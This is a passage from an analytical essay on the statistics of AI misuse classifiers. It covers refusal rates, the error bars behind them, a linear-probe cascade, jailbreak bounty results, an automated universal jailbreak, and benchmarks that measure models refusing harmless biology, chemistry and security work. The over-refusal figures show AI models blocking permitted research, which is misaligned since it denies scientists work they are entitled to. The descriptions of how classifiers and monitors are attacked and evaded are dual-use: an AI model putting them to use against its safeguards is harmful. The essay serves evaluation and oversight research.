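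The formula treats the 5,000 conversations as independent. If several came from the same person, the real uncertainty would be larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports a similar effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. In a random sample from a service as large as Claude.ai, few users would appear twice, so the interval is probably about right.

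Nineteen conversations are also few enough to read in an afternoon, and knowing what was in them would be more useful than a narrower interval. If all 19 were from working chemists, the harm from blocking them would be very different from the harm of blocking 19 garbled homework questions, even though the figure would be 0.38 points in both cases.

### Whether the rise was statistically significant

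Anthropic wrote that the 0.38-point rise was "not statistically significant" in its sample. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A reader could take this to mean that the classifiers may have added no refusals.

The statement probably comes from the way Anthropic drew its error bars. It calculated one for the refusal rate with classifiers and another for the rate without them, as if each rate came from its own group of users. Suppose the model alone refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations, an invented figure, and the guarded system refused 119. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is

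√(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000 + 0.0238 × 0.9762 / 5,000) ≈ 0.29 points

The 95 percent interval for the rise then runs from −0.19 to 0.95 percentage points. Because it includes zero, the rise isn't significant. With this method, the rise isn't significant whenever the model alone refuses more than about 0.8 percent of conversations.

But the two systems handled the same conversations. Most of the uncertainty between two separate groups comes from the possibility that one group happened to ask more sensitive questions, and that can't happen when there is only one group. Miller, who also works at Anthropic, recommends taking the difference on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences:

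SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

*d* is 1 for a conversation that only the guarded system refused and 0 for one that both systems treated alike. With 19 ones and 4,981 zeros, the standard error is about 0.09 points, less than a third of the earlier value. The rise is more than four standard errors above zero, which is significant by any normal standard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates the same effect with exam scores, where a ten-point gap between two models is stronger evidence if both took the same exam.

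Even this test is hardly necessary for a classifier. When Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on chemistry questions, they ran the classifiers over answers that the model had already written and counted the extra blocks. If they treated the 5,000 conversations the same way, the classifiers could add refusals but not remove them. Classifiers that added none would then have scored exactly zero in any sample, so a single extra block would show that the true rate was above zero. That leaves only the size of the rate to estimate, and the interval for it is 0.24 to 0.59 percent.

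Anthropic could still be right only if it generated fresh answers for the guarded system. The model might then by chance have answered some requests that it had refused the first time, which would make the 19 a net figure. If, for example, 30 conversations became refusals and 11 became answers, the rise would still be significant, at about three standard errors. It would stop being significant only if around 95 conversations had changed, with 57 becoming refusals and 38 becoming answers, and the model would have to be quite inconsistent for that to happen.

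Even then, "not significant" would be poor reassurance, because the interval that includes zero also includes 0.95 points, two and a half times the 0.38-point increase that Anthropic reported.

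## The 0.05 percent figure and the jailbreak resistance measured with it

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that a new classifier system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05 percent of production queries. Human red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the same system in about 198,000 attempts. Sharma and colleagues had not published both kinds of result for any classifier with a low refusal rate.

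### A sensitive probe and a slower second opinion

The system screens every exchange with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The *a* terms are activations, the *w* terms are weights and *b* is a constant. The sum *z* is called a logit. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful, so a logit of zero means 50 percent.

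The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. In training, the researchers averaged its logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one dangerous-sounding word in a history essay wouldn't trigger a false alarm by itself. They also penalized confident mistakes most heavily, since a single high score can stop a whole answer. Without these two changes, the probe let more attacks through at the same refusal rate.

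When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5 percent of traffic. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × Haiku classifier

Suppose a nurse asks how to decontaminate patients after a chlorine leak. The probe gives a logit of 1.0, or 73 percent, which we'll assume is enough to escalate the exchange. The Haiku classifier gives −3.0. The final score is (0.55 × 1.0) + (0.45 × −3.0) = −0.80, or 31 percent. If the system refuses only when the score is above zero, the nurse gets an answer and never learns that the exchange was escalated. A disguised weapons request with logits of 1.0 and 2.0 would score 1.45 and be refused.

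This is why the probe can be oversensitive with little effect on users. If it refused everything it now escalates, it would turn away 55,000 of every million queries. The complete system refuses 500, so more than 99 percent of escalated queries still get through. When the probe raises a false alarm, the developer has to run the Haiku classifier once, and the user has, at most, a short delay.

The probe also needs to be sensitive, because the Haiku classifier never receives an attack that the probe misses. In an earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples, and relied on the slower classifier to filter out the false alarms.

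The researchers kept the probe's score in the sum, rather than using the Haiku classifier alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. They tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging helps most when errors differ, and the combination stopped more attacks than either part did alone. The researchers chose the best weights using the same test exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe was also unsuitable for use alone, partly because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

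### The four systems side by side

Cunningham and colleagues compare this probe cascade with three other systems. The first is their own rebuild of the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. The second is the single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. The third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers, in which a small one screens everything and a larger one rechecks what the small one flags.

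| System | Production queries refused | Compute relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 18.71 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 8.85 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 8.78 |
| Probe cascade (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5.05 |

The probe cascade uses the least compute and has the lowest vulnerability rate, but it refuses 140 more queries per million than the two-classifier cascade, an increase of nearly 40 percent. Differences in traffic may account for some of that increase.

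In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier processes all traffic, using about a third of the compute the large one would need for the same traffic. The large one processes about a tenth of traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that. Replacing the small classifier with the probe, which uses almost no compute and escalates only 5.5 percent of traffic, lowers the total to about 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

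The headline figure is a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which used half again as much compute as the older pair of classifiers. Relative to the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1 percent of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. This fits the 29-fold reduction, which would cut the 23.7 percent overhead from 2025 to about 0.8 percent. The same Haiku classifier would add a larger percentage to Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run.

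A developer who wanted only to avoid blocking harmless users would therefore have kept the two-classifier cascade. If we again take 23.7 percent as the older pair's overhead, that cascade would add about 6.6 percent to the cost of running the model, compared with 0.8 percent for the probe cascade. Switching to the probe cascade therefore saves nearly 6 percent of the cost of running the model but adds 140 refusals per million queries, some of them correct. Whether the saving justifies the extra refusals depends on how much a wrongful refusal harms the user, which the paper doesn't measure.

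### A fall of 87 percent, or of about a third

Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system, which added 0.38 percentage points of refusals. The drop is 32 percent when compared with the rebuilt older pair, which refused 0.073 percent. Both figures are correct, but only the 32 percent drop is a useful measure of the new design's effect.

The rate fell by 0.33 percentage points, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Of that fall, 0.307 points, or 93 percent, came between the system of Sharma and colleagues and the rebuilt pair. Both used separate input and output classifiers, so the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe can't have caused that part of the fall.

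Higher thresholds may have caused most of the drop in the production figure. The WildChat setting fell from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1 percent, and the production figure also fell about fivefold. The match is partly coincidental, because the first setting was an upper limit and the second was a target.

The change from counting conversations to counting queries could explain just as much. If the average conversation contains five queries and the classifier blocks one query in each conversation it interrupts, then blocking 0.38 percent of conversations means blocking 0.076 percent of queries. That would account for almost all of the difference between the two systems without any change in the classifiers.

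Other differences tend to raise the newer system's flag rate. The system covers all CBRN weapons, and the rate includes queries that the model would have refused anyway. The traffic also changed. If coding agents, which send many queries per task, made up a larger share of it by late 2025, the refusal rate per query would have fallen even if chemists and biologists were blocked as often as before.

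The older number is also imprecise. Its 95 percent interval is 0.24 to 0.59, so the fall could be from 79 to 92 percent, before allowing for these differences. Anthropic's summary applies the 0.05 percent to "harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues count refusals among all queries, so the rate for harmless ones is, if anything, lower.

The comparison with the rebuilt pair avoids most of these problems, since both figures count queries and both systems cover the same kinds of weapons. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of the measurement, so the 0.05 percent could come from a shadow deployment, which flags queries without blocking them, and the rebuilt pair's 0.073 percent from live blocking. In that case, retries by blocked users would have raised only the rebuilt pair's rate, and the difference in method could explain part of the improvement of about a third.

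In that comparison, most of the benefit to users came from reading the prompt and the answer together. The exchange classifier alone cut refusals by 48 percent, from 0.073 to 0.038 percent. The two-classifier cascade barely changed that rate, and the probe cascade raised it, reversing about a third of the reduction.

### One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get the guarded model to answer eight prohibited questions. As in the 2025 bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted one. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five questions. Their discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of attempts.

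The rates for the four systems rest on very few discoveries. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

λ<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

A 95 percent interval contains every λ that would not make the observed count surprising. For the probe cascade, the count is 1. If λ were 5.57, the chance of finding one vulnerability or none would be e<sup>−5.57</sup> × (1 + 5.57), or 2.5 percent, so 5.57 is the upper limit. If λ were 0.025, the chance of finding at least one would also be 2.5 percent, which gives the lower limit. Dividing both by 198,000 attempts gives 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

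| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | 95% interval, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The probe cascade could be far more resistant than the older pair, or it could be somewhat less resistant.

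Two intervals can overlap even when a real difference exists, so it helps to test the difference directly. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts against the older pair and the probe cascade combined. The probe cascade received 22 percent of those attempts, so we would expect it to have about three of the 14 vulnerabilities if both systems were equally vulnerable, but it had one. With equally vulnerable systems, chance would leave the probe cascade with one or none about 15 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the probe cascade is better.

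Pooling the three newer systems, which all score the answer together with the prompt, gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two older systems. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance between 4 and 5 percent of the time. The grouping makes sense, but the evidence is a little weaker if the grouping was chosen after seeing the counts. Overall, there is decent evidence that scoring the prompt and answer together makes a classifier harder to break, but almost no evidence for ranking the three newer systems against one another.

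These intervals understate the uncertainty because attempts aren't independent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the probe cascade. That works out to 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts must have been scripted or only slightly different from one another. Sending 1,000 variations of a failed idea lowers the discovery rate but reveals little more about the system than the first few variations did.

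The rules of the bounty also changed between tests. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, to practice on. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that answered more questions. These changes should have helped or motivated the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But participants no longer had to spend credits on each query, which may have encouraged them to send more queries per idea and so lowered the rate without the cascades being any harder to break. The new questions could also have been harder or easier than the old ones.

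Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the older pair's minimum is the fastest of 13 discoveries, which will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-classifier cascade was 33 hours.

No attack on the probe cascade got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the one serious attack got answers to six or seven, so it was a universal jailbreak in the looser sense of working on most questions.

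Even a successful jailbreak may give an attacker worse help than the unguarded model would. Anthropic reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. Others lowered the score much less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find strategies that preserve more of the model's ability.

Although it is uncertain which system is best, the result shows that a system that refuses one query in 2,000 can withstand many hundreds of hours of paid human attack with only one serious failure. The 2025 paper left open whether this was possible.

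### Attackers outside the bounty

A bounty tests a system against the people who choose to take part. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-classifier cascade without finding an attack that got it to answer every question in full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty on the probe cascade was about a third as large, so the fact that participants found no universal jailbreak is poor evidence that experts couldn't find one.

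The American and British government institutes for testing AI, US CAISI and UK AISI, evaluated several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. On February 17, 2026, weeks after the new paper appeared, UK AISI announced an automated attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes it as the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It also defeated the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The abstract refers to Constitutional Classifiers as a family, so the attack may not have defeated the exact system behind the 0.05 percent figure. Developing the attack triggers many flags, and Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to look for suspicious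 patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that its automated red-teaming system did better than the best human submissions from bounties held between April and September. The comparison covers eight questions and three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons, 24 combinations in all. The automated system did better on 23 and tied on one, in 24 to 48 hours rather than weeks or months.

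The human results in at least one biology bounty had looked reassuring. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. A low count from a human bounty can therefore mean that participants ran out of time or ideas while serious weaknesses remained. These tests used later classifiers than the probe cascade of January 2026, but the figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts comes from the same kind of test.

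Anthropic has also added a layer that looks for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after its response. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A classifier that refused 1 percent of harmless requests would block 20 times as many as the probe cascade does. The rate is tolerable here because a flag doesn't take away the user's answer, which is also why the probe can escalate 5.5 percent of traffic.

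None of these measurements covers traffic on which the classifiers aren't running. Cunningham and colleagues warn that software faults can work as effective jailbreaks, and report finding such faults during development and red-teaming. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap in coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the month of the shadow deployment, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic later searched the exchanges with another model and had staff read the most suspicious ones that weren't deliberate tests. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

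## How a low average can hide high block rates among scientists

The 0.05 percent figure is an average over everyone who used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that looks for weapons-related chemistry and biology will probably make most of its mistakes on people who ask about chemistry and biology. If those people send only a small part of the traffic, the classifier could block them often and still have a very low average.

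### The average as a mixture

Divide the traffic into one sensitive field, such as chemistry, and everything else. If *s* is the field's share of traffic, then

overall rate = *s* × (rate in the field) + (1 − *s*) × (rate elsewhere)

Suppose a service receives a million queries, 1 percent of them about chemistry, and its classifier blocks 5 percent of the chemistry queries and nothing else. The classifier blocks 500 of the 10,000 chemistry queries, or 0.05 percent of all traffic. A classifier that blocked one query in 2,000 in every field would have the same average block rate.

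The rate elsewhere can't be less than zero, so the rate in the field can't be more than the overall rate divided by *s*. This gives an upper limit for each size of field:

| Field's share of traffic | Highest possible rate in the field if the average is 0.05% | Highest possible rate if the average is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 100% |

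A low average block rate should therefore reassure people in a large field, but it offers almost no reassurance to people in a small one. If toxicology made up one query in 2,000, a classifier could block every toxicology query and still block only 0.05 percent of queries overall. These figures are upper limits, though, and the true rates could be far lower.

### Three sets of chemistry questions

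Sharma and colleagues measured how often their 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers blocked ordinary chemistry. The answer depended heavily on which chemistry they used.

| Set | What it contains | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, chemistry | Multiple-choice questions at school and college level | 1.50% |
| WildChat, chemistry | 1,000 samples from real ChatGPT conversations | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused itself |
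| GPQA, chemistry | Graduate-level questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search | 26.05% |

MMLU and GPQA are standard tests of a model's knowledge, not samples of what people ask. Each question counts equally, however often people would ask something like it. GPQA's questions were also chosen for their difficulty, while a working chemist's requests include emails, unit conversions and plotting code. A 26 percent block rate on GPQA therefore doesn't mean that chemists would have a quarter of their requests blocked.

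The classifiers blocked the graduate-level questions on one exam about 17 times as often as the easier questions on the other. Sharma and colleagues think that judging technical content takes more understanding of chemistry than their classifiers had, and they found that larger classifiers generally did better. If the same pattern holds in real use, users who know more chemistry get blocked more often.

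The WildChat set is the closest of the three to real use. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each WildChat conversation was about chemistry and kept those it was at least 99 percent confident were. They then drew 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn queries at random. The classifiers' 3.4 percent is 34 of these 1,000 queries, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 2.4 to 4.7 percent.

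The paper calls these queries benign, but the filter it describes selects only by topic, so the classifiers may have been right to block a few of the 34. The researchers had also used WildChat to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which could make the rate a little lower than it would be on new conversations. They chose an even split between single-turn and multi-turn queries rather than matching it to how people use chatbots. Even so, 3.4 percent is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points that the same system added on Claude.ai traffic as a whole.

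### Working backwards from 0.38 percent

Nobody has published chemistry's share of Claude.ai traffic, but the mixture formula limits it. If every one of the 0.38 points came from chemistry conversations, chemistry's share would be the overall rate divided by the rate in chemistry:

- at the WildChat rate, 0.38 / 3.4 ≈ 11 percent of traffic
- at the GPQA rate, 0.38 / 26.05 ≈ 1.5 percent of traffic

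The first figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 percent, because 0.38 and 3.4 both come from small counts.

It seems unlikely that a ninth of what people ask Claude is chemistry. Suppose the true share was 2 percent, or 100 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. At the WildChat rate, the classifiers would have blocked three or four of those, so about 15 of the 19 added refusals would have been about something else. Some may have been coded messages, since the input classifier also blocks ciphers. Chemists would still have had a much higher block rate than other people, but most of the blocked conversations would not have been about chemistry.

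At the GPQA rate, the same 100 conversations would have produced 26 refusals, more than there were in the whole sample. So unless chemistry makes up less than 1.5 percent of traffic, most of the chemistry people bring to Claude must be easier for the classifiers than GPQA is.

### Equal averages, more blocked science

The 2026 paper more directly suggests that the block rate among scientists can differ from the average. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though they had set each to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference or describe the requests.

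In the finished system, the Haiku classifier should remove many of these false alarms, but the probe still has more than half the weight in the final score, so some of its tendency to flag science may remain. The system produces 140 more refusals per million than the two-classifier cascade. If all of them fell on a field with 1 percent of the traffic, they would raise that field's block rate by 1.4 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues don't break the 0.05 percent down by field, so there is no way to check how the refusals are distributed.

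### What outsiders found in biology

Outside researchers can't see production traffic, so they write test requests and send them to the models. Three such benchmarks for biology appeared between May and July 2026, and their results for the same models differ widely.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested 52 models on 144 biology questions that the researchers think a model should always answer. Experts with PhDs wrote the questions, and the researchers asked each model every question ten times. Most models answered more than 98 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3 percent. These refusals were mostly on themes such as basic virology or biosafety, which the researchers had included because they are close to dangerous ones.

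Another group of Claude models refused between about 11 and 14 percent of the questions. It included the larger models of the 4.5 generation, the generation that the classifier system with the 0.05 percent average was built to guard. The refusals include the models' own as well as classifier blocks, and the classifiers may have changed since the shadow deployment in December 2025. Even so, a 12 percent refusal rate on questions like these is compatible with a 0.05 percent average if such questions make up less than about one query in 240.

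*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which work through a task in many steps, on 61 tasks adapted from published biology. One task, designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenoms. Each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent was tested three times per task. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent, and Claude Opus models refused most often.

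This benchmark also counts blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the tasks and the model refused another 4 percent. The model's low refusal rate suggests that it would have attempted most of the tasks that the filter blocked.

Wintermute and colleagues say that the tasks are not "perfectly safe" ones that an ideal agent would never refuse. They also chose tasks that contain alarming words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", so the rates describe the more suspicious-looking part of a biologist's work. Because a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail, the refusal rate per task can be much higher than the rate per message.

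The highest rates come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, with the same type of task but a different target protein. In the harmless version, the target was a human protein with no biosecurity flag. In the other two, it came from a dangerous pathogen or was a toxin or another tightly regulated agent. On the harmless version, Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the time, and 13 of the 19 models refused 6 percent or less.

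| Harmless or routine requests | Refused by GPT-5.5 | Refused by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Short biology questions (Marshall and colleagues) | About 2% or less | 21.3% |
| Agent tasks from published research (Wintermute and colleagues) | 44% | Not given separately; up to 74% for Opus models |
| Protein design with human targets (Weidener and colleagues) | 57.9% | 76.6% |

Much of this spread probably reflects real differences between the requests. A student who asks GPT-5.5 how viruses enter cells will almost always get an answer, while someone who asks it to design a protein often won't. Because biology includes both kinds of request, a single block rate for the field would understate how often protein designers are blocked, just as the overall average understates how often biologists are.

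Some of the spread may come from how the studies measured refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 91.5 percent of the harmless protein tasks. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the same model refused less than 30 percent of the requests that were meant to be dangerous and almost none of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues reached many of the models through intermediary services and counted anything a service filtered out as a refusal, which may have raised Kimi's rate. Their results for Claude are easier to believe, because they reached it through Anthropic's own interface and the other two benchmarks also found Claude models to be the strictest.

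### Security work, and a little chemistry

The best outside measurement for cybersecurity comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from someone with permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall, with rates of 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3.

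The refusal rate varied a lot with the task. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware, but none of those about reading logs. Students who said they were authorized were refused more often than those who didn't, at 21.8 percent compared with 11.6 percent. When the researchers removed the claim of authorization from those prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent.

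These numbers also show the mixture formula at work on real data. The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the rest. For the overall rate to be 12.2 percent, only about 5 percent of the prompts can have contained such words:

0.05 × 30.5 + 0.95 × 11.2 ≈ 12.2

So a refusal rate nearly three times as high for one prompt in 20 raised the average by only a single point.

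Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted vague answers as refusals. They measured the models' own refusals, so none of these percentages is a block rate for a misuse classifier. The study does show that defenders' requests resemble attackers' closely enough to cause frequent mistakes, and a classifier that reads the same text faces the same difficulty.

There is much less outside evidence on chemists. Weidener and colleagues cite a test by Noever and McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 percent of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. Questions about controlled substances are a small and unusual part of chemistry, so that rate can't tell us how often chemists in general are refused.

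### Complaints

Scientists have also complained in public. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one diabetes researcher reports that the model pauses for an extra check on every turn and occasionally blocks completely harmless requests. Another user objects that researchers in small labs often pay for personal accounts and can't get the access OpenAI offers to institutions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduces the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, a co-author, describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration".

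Such accounts can't be used to calculate a block rate, because people who get their answers have no reason to start a thread about it, and nobody knows how many requests lie behind each complaint. They can reveal problems that the percentages leave out. The diabetes researcher, for example, was annoyed enough by the pauses to consider switching to Claude, though they wouldn't count as blocks in any of the figures above.

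### The figure that would settle it

To find out how much scientists lose, we would need block rates on harmless requests by subject or profession, with each kind of request counted as often as people really make it. No benchmark does this. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude models refused 10.1 percent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 percent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. A scientist who makes nine requests of the first kind for every one of the second would face a refusal rate of about 17 percent. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 76 percent. The benchmark's average for Claude, 43.8 percent, depends on how many prompts of each kind it happens to include.

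Only the developers have the traffic to measure block rates by field properly, and they would need only a small part of it. Measuring a block rate of around 5 percent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 requests from the field. If the field is 1 percent of traffic, the developer has to sort about 180,000 requests by subject to find them. Sharma and colleagues already did this kind of sorting on all of WildChat, about a million conversations. Around 90 of the 1,800 requests would be blocked, few enough for experts to read and decide which were harmless. Developers sometimes publish relative figures, but these can't replace this measurement. Anthropic reports cutting biology fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent, but not what share of biology requests still trigger one.

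Rates by profession would show how often a classifier blocks a person's requests overall, which rates by subject can't, but they are harder to get because developers mostly don't know what their users do for a living. Suppose a toxicologist sends 100 requests a week, 20 of them about toxicology, and the classifier blocks five, all about toxicology. It has blocked 5 percent of the toxicologist's requests overall but 25 percent of those about toxicology, so the overall rate understates how often the tool fails them in the work they were trained to do.

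## Broad blocking on more capable models in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately blocked nearly all of biology. Its safeguards still triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Over the next three months, Anthropic changed what the classifiers did four times, sometimes to block more and sometimes to block less, and published a different kind of figure each time.

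| Date in 2026 | Change | Figure that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| June 10 | Hidden safeguards on AI-development requests become visible | About 0.03% of traffic, for the hidden version |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns from a suspension with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of attempts with one jailbreak technique blocked |
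| August 7 | A narrower biology classifier replaces the first one | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with narrower cybersecurity rules | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |

### The launch

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organizations as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. At launch, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later said it had launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

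Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on this approach because it worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

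The 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices, who would need help with many steps of making a known weapon. The new concern is experts working on a new weapon, who might need help with only a few research problems and could ask about them in the same words as a vaccine developer. Anthropic judged in its system card for Fable 5 that the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons, although it fell short of the company's threshold for replacing world-leading specialists. A classifier has to block a good deal of ordinary research biology to keep that help from experts, so its block rate depends on how many users do biology as well as on how many mistakes it makes.

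That reasoning covers virology but not a question about a blood test, so blocking the question was a mistake even under Anthropic's own rules. The company accepted such mistakes to release the model sooner. It estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, describes the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

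Users quickly noticed the overblocking. It became a running joke, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. As late as August, one person complained that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users described harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

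Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8. longform.social lists incident response, detection and basic forensics among the tasks. One person's first tests can't show how often this happens, but they fit with Anthropic's later statement that it had made the safety margin in cybersecurity much larger than in any previous launch. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent evaluators also couldn't fully test Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

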